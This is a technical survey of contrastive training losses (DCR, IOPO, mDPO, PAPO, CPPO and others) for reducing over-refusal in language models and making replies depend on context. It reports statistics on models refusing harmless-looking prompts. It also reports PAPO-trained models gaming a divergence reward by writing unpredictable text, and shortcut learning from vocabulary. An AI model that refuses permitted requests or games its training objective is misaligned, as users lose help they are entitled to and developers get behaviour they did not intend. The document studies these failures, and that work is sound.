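
The published proof contains an error. It shows that the product of two gradient sizes is at most a certain average, which is at least the similarity of the states. It then concludes that the product is at most the similarity, which doesn't follow. The resulting bound can be negative, but the product can't. The simplest version of the bound also ignores the weights of the later layers because they are frozen. However, Lu and colleagues freeze them only in the first stage, and refusals spread in the second.

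The proposition therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. The better evidence is that the estimated gradient similarity between harmful and harmless-looking prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage, while other similarities changed only slightly.

### Results and costs

The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B. Compliance is the share of harmless-looking prompts that the model answers, given as a mean over five sets of prompts and calculated from the published scores. Safety is the share of safe responses to 938 harmful prompts. Quality is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a method's answers to general instructions over those of the model with refusal training alone, so 50% means no difference.

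| Method | XSTest | OR-Bench | Mean of five sets | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | 66% | 34% | 71% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Harmless-looking prompts added to it | 74% | 53% | 77% | 95% | 49.9% |
| DCR | 93% | 71% | 89% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Surgical (steering) | 93% | 71% | 89% | 93% | 35.7% |
| SCANS (steering) | 84% | 50% | 83% | 94% | 45.5% |

DCR made the model answer far more harmless-looking requests and left safety almost unchanged. If we count every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, the context gap (the difference in refusal rate between the harmful prompts and OR-Bench) grew from 29 to 65 percentage points. A keyword filter classified responses as compliant or not, but DCR's scores were similar when GPT-5.1 judged the responses of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B instead (96% rather than 98% on XSTest).

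Surgical and SCANS are steering methods, which add or remove refusal-related vectors in a finished model's internal states. Surgical matched DCR's mean compliance on Qwen2.5-7B, but GPT-4o-mini rated its answers much lower. On LLaMA-3-8B, SCANS scored 86% on OR-Bench, compared with 85% for DCR, but was less safe, at 88% compared with 91%. DCR's main advantage over steering is therefore that it combines high compliance with reasonable safety and quality.

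DCR can also make a model less accurate on science questions. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 45% with refusal training alone to 39% with DCR. On the harder ARC questions, its accuracy fell from 56% to 51%, although Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 51% to 59%.

Longer contrastive training increases compliance but reduces general ability. When Lu and colleagues extended it from one epoch (one pass through the data) to five on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compliance on XSTest rose from 90% to 99%, but accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell from 77% to 70% and quality fell from 50.3% to 44.3%. They state that three epochs gave the highest compliance on all five sets, but their figures are higher for five epochs on four of them. The exception is OR-Bench, where the three-epoch score is 93% in this comparison but 83% in the main results. If 83% is correct, compliance did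 not peak at three epochs on any set, and choosing how long to train meant trading general ability against compliance.

### Harm or writing style

The contrastive term could have trained the model to separate the two datasets instead of harmful and harmless requests. The harmless-looking prompts all came from XSTest, a hand-written test set, and the harmful ones all came from HH-RLHF. A model could reach low loss by recognising the style of each source. The high score on XSTest can't rule this out, because the model had trained on the same 250 prompts.

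The other four sets of harmless-looking prompts are more informative. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance also rose from 87% to 96% on CoCoNot, from 87% to 94% on OKTest and from 80% to 91% on PHTest, so the model also complies with prompts that aren't written like those in XSTest. The safety score is evidence that the model doesn't refuse only prompts written like those in HH-RLHF, because the 938 harmful prompts came from other collections. The compliance scores can't show this, since a model that refused only HH-RLHF-style prompts would comply with all of these sets.

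A stricter test uses harmful and harmless prompts from the same source. Lu and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. During the second stage, they tracked the probability of refusal on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and its 300 harmful ones, which were not in the training data. The probability rose for the harmful prompts and stayed stable for the harmless ones, whereas a model that sorted prompts only by source would have treated both groups alike. Qwen could still have memorised the 250 harmless prompts, so the test should be repeated with new prompts of both kinds.

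### Comparisons with equal data

The comparison between DCR and fine-tuning with added harmless-looking prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive term. DCR also used 500 harmful prompts that the other model never saw. Also, if Lu and colleagues added all 250 XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data, these made up only about 1% of it, whereas the first stage of DCR uses only harmful and harmless-looking prompts. A larger share of harmless-looking prompts might have produced much of the same improvement with the ordinary loss.

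Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that it would. They fine-tuned several chat models on 500 examples, 100 of which were harmless-looking prompts with helpful answers. They then trained the same models on the same data with a version of Circle loss added at the last layer, and retrained DCR with harmless-looking prompts from the same sources. The table gives mean compliance over five test sets, calculated from their published scores.

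| Model | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss plus contrastive term | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76.0% | 80.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.5% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | not reported | 93.1% |

DCR had no consistent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning here. It was also less safe on all four models, by 2 to 7 prompts out of 100 on JailbreakBench. However, the developers of a rival method ran this comparison and kept most of DCR's original settings. They also applied DCR to chat models that had already learned to refuse, whereas Lu and colleagues designed the contrastive stage to come before refusal training.

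The middle column is a fairer test of a contrastive term, because only the term differs. Adding the term gained 4.6 percentage points on Gemma and about 1 point on each Llama model. Across five seeds, the results of ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation below 1 point on every test set, so the gain on Gemma is probably real, but the two Llama gains are small enough to be uncertain.

The term seems to have a larger effect when combined with a second technique, which Chen and colleagues designed to stop refusals from spreading. Before each update, they take the ten directions that dominate the gradients of harmful prompts and remove them from the gradients of harmless-looking prompts. With this technique in place, the contrastive term added about 3 points on each of the three models. The full method, GOAL, reached 85.7% on Gemma and about 90% on both Llama models.

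The choice of layers may matter as much as the loss. Lu and colleagues tested DCR with only one layer per model because they lacked the computing power to try others. Chen and colleagues kept their contrastive term at the last layer but varied which layers of Llama-2-7B the training could change. Mean compliance was 90.9% when they trained layers 12 to 22 but 80.9% when they trained layers 14 to 24. The second figure is lower than ordinary fine-tuning achieved with layers 12 to 22. DCR's results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with other layers.

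### Related methods

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, used a *triplet loss* to make models resist attacks that trick them into harmful answers. It compares a state $a$ with a state $p$ that it should resemble and a state $n$ that it should not:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m,\; 0\big)$$

The loss is zero once $a$ is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin $m$. Simko and colleagues used it to keep the states of harmless exchanges close to those of the original model and far from the average harmful state. A second triplet moved harmful states away from their original positions and towards each other. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that manipulate the model's input vectors had a success rate of 12%, compared with 29% against an earlier defence. Including artificially difficult harmful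 states in training reduced the rate from 12% to 5%.

In the ablation, removing only the part of the loss that separates harmless from harmful states made little difference overall. It weakened the defence against attacks written as text and strengthened it against attacks on the input vectors. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from the other parts. But the harmless examples were general conversations, which are easy to distinguish from harmful ones, so separation could matter more for harmless-looking requests.

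Simko and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each took their harmful prompts from different datasets than their harmless ones, so their contrastive terms could also have trained the model to separate prompts by style. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) moves the states of harmless-looking prompts towards those of clearly harmless ones, so these states have a target as well as something to move away from.

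Over-refusal can also be reduced without any training. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, compare the model's next-word probabilities with and without an instruction to refuse, and use the difference to make refusals more or less likely as the model writes. On Llama 3 8B, this cut refusals of harmless-looking prompts from 32.6% to 16.6%, while the model still refused about 99% of malicious prompts. Any contrastive training method should have to beat this baseline, which needs neither paired data nor access to internal states.

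## Contrasting output probabilities across contexts

Qian and Yan, like Lu and colleagues, separate a model's internal states and rely on another part of training to turn the separation into different replies. A more direct approach compares the probabilities that the model assigns to replies in different contexts. The model samples its replies from these probabilities, so increasing the difference between them also changes its behaviour, although the change may be too small to notice.

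### Direct preference optimisation

Most methods of this kind build on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Each training example has a context $c$, a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training. The *log-ratio* of a reply,

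$$\rho(r \mid c) = \ln \frac{\pi(r \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid c)}$$

is positive if training has made the reply more probable in that context. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(r^+ \mid c) - \rho(r^- \mid c)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and approaches zero as the preferred reply gains on the rejected one.

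Suppose every training example has an offensive turn, with a denial as the preferred reply and a supportive reply as the rejected one. For simplicity, also suppose that these are the only two possible replies and that the original model chooses each half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.59 if training raises the probability of a denial to 0.9, and to 0.49 if training raises it to 0.99. This loss, like any that only compares replies within one context, is just as low for a model that denies everything as for one that denies only offensive turns.

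Adding ordinary turns with the opposite preference removes this solution, as in the preference-reversal dataset of Pitis and colleagues.

Training on more contexts teaches a model to use them only if the right answer changes from one to another. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to train a model on the same two replies in four settings: with a misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant material and no added context. One reply is correct and the other follows the misleading hint. This design stops topic and length from distinguishing the settings, but the correct reply is the same in all four, so a model could satisfy the preferences by ignoring the hints.

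### Matched pairs minus mismatched pairs

A single number can capture whether replies depend on context in the right way. Take an offensive turn $c_1$, an ordinary turn $c_0$, a denial $r_d$ and a supportive reply $r_s$. The matched pairs are the denial with the offensive turn and the supportive reply with the ordinary turn. The score is the sum of their log-probabilities minus the sum for the two mismatched pairs:

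$$D = \big[\ln \pi(r_d \mid c_1) + \ln \pi(r_s \mid c_0)\big] - \big[\ln \pi(r_s \mid c_1) + \ln \pi(r_d \mid c_0)\big]$$

With only two possible replies, the table gives the score for four models.

| Probability of denying an offensive turn | Probability of denying an ordinary turn | Score $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −3.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 3.04 |

Blanket denial scores 0, as does any behaviour that is the same in both contexts. Unlike the distances in Qian and Yan's loss terms, the score can be negative, which happens when a model applies the rule in reverse.

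The score isn't affected by how probable a reply is in general. A short, common reply such as "I know, right?" has a high probability after almost any remark, but the score subtracts its probability in one context from its probability in the other, so whatever is common to both cancels out.

The model in the table's last row supports 70% of offensive remarks, yet it has the same score as the model in the second row. The score measures only a form of context gap (the log of the odds ratio), so another part of the loss has to control the probabilities themselves.

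The score also imposes a stricter rule than the one with a single forbidden cell. The single-cell rule allows a chatbot to disagree with an ordinary remark, but raising $D$ without limit would eventually drive such disagreement to zero. A developer who wants to keep some of it has to stop raising $D$ at a margin.

### IOPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, turned the comparison into a training loss for text models. They wanted models to follow instructions with several detailed constraints, such as a required format or a word to avoid. Each training item has two instructions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that differ slightly in their constraints, and a suitable response to each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The instruction is the context here. Their published formula is an average of two longer expressions, but it simplifies to

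$$\mathcal{L}_{IOPO} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_1 \mid x_1) + \rho(y_2 \mid x_2) - \rho(y_2 \mid x_1) - \rho(y_1 \mid x_2)]\big)$$

This is the matched-minus-mismatched score with log-ratios in place of log-probabilities. It therefore measures how much training has changed the model's ability to distinguish the instructions, and a score of 0 means no change.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of about 119,000 instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each, and trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained versions that used the same two instructions and two responses but compared them differently. One compared the two responses to each instruction, which amounts to DPO in both contexts. Another compared the two instructions for each response. The table gives means of eight scores from four benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

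| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Comparing responses, for both instructions | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Comparing instructions, for both responses | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

IOPO beat ordinary DPO by 2.8 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. Using DPO in both contexts gave a little under half of this gain, so part of the improvement came from the data, as in the J-ICL experiments. That leaves about 1.5 points for the joint loss.

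Zhang and colleagues conclude that models need to learn preferences over both instructions and responses. The algebra suggests a different reading. Adding up the two comparisons between responses gives

$$[\rho(y_1 \mid x_1) - \rho(y_2 \mid x_1)] + [\rho(y_2 \mid x_2) - \rho(y_1 \mid x_2)]$$

and adding up the two comparisons between instructions gives the same four terms with the same signs. IOPO therefore doesn't contain a separate preference over instructions that an ablation could remove. The three versions differ only in whether the logistic function applies to each comparison or to their sum.

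Applying it to the sum is more lenient in one respect, because a large success in one context can compensate for a failure in the other. The model in the last row of the table of scores above has the wrong preference on offensive turns. DPO in both contexts would penalise this separately, but IOPO would treat the model like the one in the second row if the original model had denied half of all remarks. IOPO's better results may therefore come from how the joint loss guides training, for instance because its argument is about twice as large, rather than from a stricter objective.

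The gains were also uneven. On IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check, Qwen's strict score rose from 52.7 with DPO to 59.9 with IOPO, but most other improvements were between 1 and 3 points. Each setting has one score, so the variation between training runs is unknown. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model changes its answer when one constraint changes, which would have measured the context gap directly.

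IOPO needs the probabilities of four input-output combinations per item, while DPO needs two. Training with IOPO used about twice as much memory as training with DPO and took 34 hours instead of 26.

### mDPO and an ignored image

The clearest evidence that DPO can teach a preference that ignores the context comes from models that take both an image and a question. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preferences between answers to questions about images. They then repeated the training without the images. The second model did as well as the first, or slightly better, on a test of whether answers match the image. DPO had apparently taught Bunny which answers sound better, with no measurable contribution from the images.

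Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first keeps the preferred answer $y$ and the question $q$ fixed and compares the original image $m$ with a damaged copy $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{image} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y \mid m, q) - \rho(y \mid m', q)]\big)$$

This term doesn't reward a model that gives the answer the same probability with either image. But it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If we apply it to denials, a model that denies 90% of offensive remarks and 30% of ordinary ones scores the same as one that denies 9% and 3%.

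The second term is an *anchor*, a penalty that holds one quantity near or above a fixed value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{anchor} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y \mid m, q) - \delta\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the default, it discourages training from making the preferred reply less probable than it was originally. Plain DPO allows this because, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, multiplying the probabilities of both replies by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. A preferred reply can fall from 10% to 1% without changing the loss if the rejected one falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the lost probability then goes to replies that nobody has rated. Wang and colleagues observed that preferred replies often became less probable under DPO.

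The table shows what each term contributed for Bunny. GPT-4 scored the answers to 96 questions. The last column is the share of image descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Training | Answer score (0–6) | Answers with invented content | Descriptions with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
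| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three terms (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term matters more than the anchor, but they work best together. Compared with DPO, the image term alone reduced the share of descriptions that mention absent objects by 10 points, the anchor alone by 4, and both together by 17. This fits the formulas, since the image term controls the difference in probability between the contexts and the anchor keeps the probability itself from falling.

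About half of mDPO's improvement in the answer score over DPO came from 12 questions that contain a false statement about the image. DPO scored 1.50 on these and mDPO 4.17. Ignoring the image does the most harm to an answer on these questions, so the result supports the explanation, but 12 questions is a small sample. Part of the reduction in invented content may also come from saying less. In a separate test, Bunny's descriptions covered 74.1% of the objects in an image with DPO and 67.4% with mDPO. On a second model, LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, the share of descriptions that mention absent objects fell from 49.0% to 35.7%, and coverage fell from 55.1% to 52.4%.

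The choice of damaged image also affected the results. When it was a crop of the original, 27.0% of descriptions mentioned absent objects, compared with 40.7% when it was a random picture. A random picture differs so much from the original that a model can reject it without using its details, just as a chatbot can tell a complaint about immigrants from a request for a soup recipe by topic alone.

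### Why changing the context differs from changing the reply

DPO rests on a derivation in which each reply has a hidden reward,

$$R(c, r) = \beta\,\rho(r \mid c) + \beta \ln Z(c)$$

where $Z(c)$ is a normalising constant that depends only on the context and is too expensive to compute. When DPO compares two replies to one prompt, $Z(c)$ appears in both rewards and cancels, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out.

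The constants don't cancel when the reply stays the same and the image changes. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises earlier methods for leaving them out, and argues that models then rely too much on uninformative images and too little on complex ones. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes the result as an uncontrolled offset that varies between training examples.

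Matched-minus-mismatched comparisons avoid the problem because each context appears in one matched and one mismatched pair, so its constant cancels. This is an advantage of IOPO's formula over mDPO's image term. However, the objection is about whether the loss has the meaning that DPO's theory gives it, and the image term clearly improved the models in practice.

### Reward models that ignore the prompt

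A reward model can also ignore the context, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then learn the same blanket preferences. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of length. If 80% of the preferred replies in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by scoring the longer reply higher, whatever the prompt.

Their remedy is to add training comparisons that reuse replies from other prompts. In some, a reply to the prompt is compared with a reply to another prompt and always wins. In others, two replies to other prompts are compared and count as a tie. A well-written reply now wins with its own prompt and loses with others, so length and style predict the result less well. The longer reply was preferred in about 60% of the original comparisons, and the additions brought this close to half.

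Many of the new comparisons are easy because a reply is obviously off topic, such as a reply about soup to a question about bicycles. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the added data and kept only the comparisons on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million examples, including the original 700,000.

The new reward model, based on Gemma-2-9b, chose the better reply 84.2% of the time on the test set RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training on the original data. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers then used each reward model to choose DPO data for a chatbot. The chatbot's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the new one, which also made its average reply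 29% shorter. A reward model designed to remove only the effect of length reached 48.3%, so much of the gain may come from length. The ties contributed little, since the win rate without them was 51.7%.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact in the data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred replies. They trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data and had them select the best of 8 or 64 replies, some of which began with the same phrase. The new model selected those replies less often.

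All of these experiments used text, but the method would need changes before it could teach a rule about stance. It ranks even a rejected reply above any reply from another conversation. After an offensive remark, it would therefore rank the rejected reply "I know, right?" above "That's not fair to them" from another thread, when the second reply is better. Generic replies also suit many remarks, so treating them as irrelevant would often be a mistake. A developer could avoid the first problem by ranking only preferred replies above those from other conversations.

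### Rewarding divergence itself

The losses in IOPO and mDPO level off as the comparison improves. Another group of methods rewards the difference between two output distributions directly, usually measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible outputs, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit, because the fraction keeps growing as $Q$ gives less probability to an outcome that is likely under $P$. In the next table, $P$ is a model's behaviour on offensive turns, where it denies 90% of remarks, and $Q$ is its behaviour on ordinary turns.

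| Probability of denying an ordinary turn | Context gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 points | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60 points | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 89 points | 3.82 |
| 0.0001 | 89.99 points | 7.96 |
| 0.000001 | 90.00 points | 12.11 |

In each of the last two steps, the divergence rises by more than 4 while the context gap barely changes. A model trained to maximise the divergence can therefore keep gaining reward from changes that no user would notice, and those changes may damage something else.

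Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, used such a term to make models attend to images. They had examined 200 mistakes by a model trained to solve problems that include diagrams, and found that 67% came from misreading the image. The model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model answers each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better-than-average ones more probable. This procedure doesn't directly reward attending to the image.

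PAPO has the model generate each answer with the intact image, then computes the probabilities of the same words with 60% of the image blacked out. The training objective adds the KL divergence between the two distributions, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$. The divergence term doesn't need to specify which behaviour is right because the checked answers determine that.

With $\gamma = 0.02$, the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 47.9% to 49.9%. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, but PAPO also included extra penalties there that the baseline lacked. The largest published gain, 17.5% over a different baseline, is misleading because that baseline broke down during training. After the researchers stabilised it, its accuracy was 62.3%, against 63.2% for PAPO.

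### How PAPO collapses

Without the extra penalties, the larger model collapsed at $\gamma = 0.02$. Its answers began sensibly, then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated them about 18% less relevant to the question than the GRPO model's, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from word to word. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to raise the divergence by writing unpredictable text.

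The smaller model tolerated a weight of 0.02 but not 0.04:

| Weight $\gamma$ (3-billion-parameter model, no extra penalties) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 47.9% |
| 0.005 | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.3% |
| 0.02 | 49.9% |
| 0.04 | 34.4% |

Accuracy improved steadily up to the last safe value of the weight, so a developer who kept raising the weight while accuracy improved could not have told from accuracy alone when to stop. A weight chosen on a small model may also be too high for a larger one.

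Other measurements did show signs of the collapse as it developed. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a word, and a growing share of words reached the upper limit. *Entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, rose both when the model was given the intact image and when it was given the masked one.

These signs suggested penalising high entropy in both conditions to prevent the collapse. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the larger model stayed stable and reached its 61.7%. At 0.03 it reached 61.1%, and at 0.01 it still collapsed late in training. Penalising entropy only with the intact image also prevented the collapse (61.1%), as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model (60.4%). Penalising entropy only with the masked image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

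The entropy penalties remove one way of inflating the divergence but don't give it an upper limit. A model can have low entropy in both conditions and still produce a large divergence if it is very confident of different words in each. In line with this, training with the penalties still failed at a weight of 0.04, and also at 0.02 when the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the original model.

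The divergence estimator may make this problem worse. The published formula is $q - \ln q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability of the output with the intact image divided by its probability with the masked one. The standard estimator uses the inverse of this ratio. For a word with a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.001 without it, the standard version gives 5.8 and the published version gives 892. If the code follows the published formula, a few words could dominate an update, so the code is worth checking before reusing the method.

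### Bounded alternatives

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, criticise PAPO for its unlimited divergence and for applying it to every word, including words that don't depend on the image and words in wrong answers. Their loss compares the model's next-word distribution for the original image with two others. One comes from a mildly altered image, for example with slightly different colours, and the other from an image that has lost most of its information. If $K^+$ is the KL divergence from the original to the mild version and $K^-$ the divergence from the original to the damaged one, the loss is

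$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\big(1 + e^{(K^+ - K^-)/\tau}\big)$$

where the constant $\tau$ is 0.1. The loss is low when damage to the image changes the model's output more than a harmless alteration does, and it can't fall below zero. For example, let $K^+$ be 0.05. Raising $K^-$ from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.01. Raising it further to 5 can gain at most another 0.01, whereas PAPO's term would reward this second increase ten times as much as the first.

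Rezaei and colleagues trained the same two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the same questions as PAPO. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller model scored 37.8% with GRPO, 38.2% with PAPO and 40.0% with CPPO. The larger one scored 46.7%, 45.9% and 48.2%. (These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The published average for the larger PAPO model, 46.8%, doesn't match its scores.)

Most of CPPO's gain in accuracy comes from choosing where to apply the bounded loss. In an ablation on a smaller dataset, GRPO scored 34.7%, and adding the loss to every word raised this only to 35.0%. Restricting the loss to the half of the words most affected by damage to the image raised the score to 36.6%, and restricting it further to better-than-average answers raised it to 38.6%.

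The benefit of the bound is more likely to be stability. In this setting, CPPO's accuracy fell from 38.6% at a weight of 0.02 to 35.2% at 0.04, but did not collapse. The comparison with PAPO is only suggestive, because the two methods' weights multiply different quantities and their training data differed. Nobody has yet tested this directly by replacing PAPO's divergence with a bounded version and changing nothing else.

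Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) raise the same objection in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, which deals with text. They want a model's reasoning to differ from the reasoning it produces when the prompt already contains the answer. They reject the natural choice, maximising the KL divergence between the two, because it has no upper limit, which a model could exploit, and because its estimates become very noisy for long texts. Instead, they use a reward of 0 or 1 and a judge that compares pairs of solutions.

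Their derivation passes through the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. This distance always lies between 0 and 1. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, such as denial, it is simply the size of the context gap. Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \;\geq\; 2\,(\text{total variation distance})^2$$

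With denial rates of 90% and 30%, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.6², or 0.72, and the divergence is 0.79. A developer who wants a wide gap between contexts can therefore train for the gap directly and lose little by ignoring the divergence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method of Lin and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 55.5% after training on mathematics, compared with 54.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 55.4% after training on medicine, compared with 53.0%. They didn't include a version that maximised the divergence, so these results don't show how much the limit matters.

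### Margins, anchors and weights for text

The mDPO, PAPO and CPPO results come from models that take images as well as text. IOPO, RRM and the work of Lin and colleagues used text alone, and none of the six studied offensive remarks. The mathematics is the same for text, so KL divergence still has no upper limit and blanket behaviour still scores zero. The particular weights and the sizes of the gains may not carry over.

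PAPO does little harm if it worsens the model's output when 60% of the image is blacked out, because nobody uses a chatbot that way. But users do send ordinary remarks, and a term that only rewards divergence could reward the model for distorting its replies to them.

For text, a safer design applies the margin loss to the matched-minus-mismatched score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(m - D,\; 0)^2$$

With a margin $m$ of 3, a model that denies every turn receives a penalty of 9, while one that denies 90% of offensive turns and 30% of ordinary ones receives none. Developers should choose the margin to match the behaviour they want. A margin of 3 suits the simplified case of two possible replies. The log-probability of a real reply is a sum over many words, so $D$ can be much larger. Developers should therefore measure $D$ on the untrained model before choosing a margin, and may need to divide it by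 the length of the replies.

The logistic loss in DPO and IOPO has no sharp margin, but a small $\beta$ acts like a wide one because it makes the loss level off later. At a score of 3.04, the gradient has fallen to 9% of its initial size if $\beta$ is 1, but only to 85% if $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used in both IOPO and mDPO.

Both contexts need anchors, because the score doesn't fix the output's probability in either. One anchor can keep denials of offensive remarks at least as probable as they were before training. For ordinary remarks, a penalty for departing from the original model's replies is more suitable, like the one López-Ávila and colleagues used for harmless prompts. Adding more anchors doesn't always help, as mDPO showed no clear improvement when they were added for rejected answers and damaged images.

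A developer should choose the weight of the contrastive loss last, because if training can increase the contrasted quantity without limit, a low weight only slows its growth. The developer should try several weights on the model that will be used, and track entropy and the output probabilities in both contexts as well as the loss. If the contrastive loss keeps improving after the gap between contexts has stopped widening, the margin is too large or the measure has no limit.

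## How a model can meet the objective without learning the rule

A contrastive term is low whenever a model treats two groups of inputs differently enough, whatever the reason, so the model can use any feature that separates the groups in the training data. Such a feature is a *shortcut* if it predicts the right behaviour in the training data but isn't what the rule is about. Better formulas can close the loopholes in Qian and Yan's distance terms, but they can't solve this problem, because it comes from the examples.

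### A chatbot that reacts to swearing

Suppose that one user turn in ten is offensive, and that 90% of offensive turns and 5% of the others contain a swear word. A thousand turns then divide as follows.

| | Swear word | No swear word |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive turns** | 90 | 10 |
| **Ordinary turns** | 45 | 855 |

A chatbot that denies every turn containing a swear word, and no others, has a context gap of 85 percentage points. Under a margin loss on the average probability of denial, it incurs no penalty if the margin is 0.8. If the margin is 1, its penalty is (1 − 0.85)², or about 0.02, compared with 1 for a chatbot that treats offensive and ordinary turns alike. A loss that compares individual turns is stricter, because the chatbot treats the two turns alike in 14% of random pairs of one offensive and one ordinary turn, and each of those pairs incurs the full penalty.

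The chatbot treats 945 of the 1,000 turns correctly. Its 55 mistakes are ten cases of polite contempt, such as "I'm sure the immigrants on my street are lovely, but they don't belong here", and 45 cases of friendly swearing, such as "That was a damn good match". It gets every turn of these two kinds wrong, but they are so rare that its accuracy on a random test set would still be 94.5%.

ToxiChat may have a similar imbalance. A classifier helped select half of its threads, so contempt that a classifier can't detect is probably rare in that half.

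### Words

An experiment in *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a model can react to vocabulary. The researchers used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that PAPO also builds on, to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then took 150 harmful requests, masked the words of each one at a time, and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. This identified the words that most affected refusal, and GPT-4o wrote a harmless counterpart to each request that reused them.

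Some of the most sensitive words were not alarming. In a request for insider-trading tips, they included "unpublished", "sophisticated" and "reveal". The harmless counterpart, a request about presenting market research at an academic conference, uses the same words.

The trained model responded safely to 98.67% of the harmful requests, but it also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones, so its context gap was only 4 points. The 94.67% may include partial answers, because Liu and colleagues counted any response with an unwarranted warning as a refusal. The model still solved 91.8% of a set of hard mathematics problems, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

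The model may have reacted to the style of the two insider-trading requests as well as their vocabulary, since both begin by asking it to imagine a scene. The only harmless prompts that Liu and colleagues describe belong to their own repair method, so this model was probably trained only on harmful prompts. If so, nothing in its training rewarded it for answering a request that contained these words. The result would then resemble that of the refusal-only experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, and would not show that training on both harmful and harmless requests fails.

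### Harmless phrasing from harmful requests

Harmful requests also contain a lot of harmless material, such as "Can you help me" or the mention of an office. A model that learns to refuse the whole request can learn to associate these harmless parts with refusal too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls them refusal triggers.

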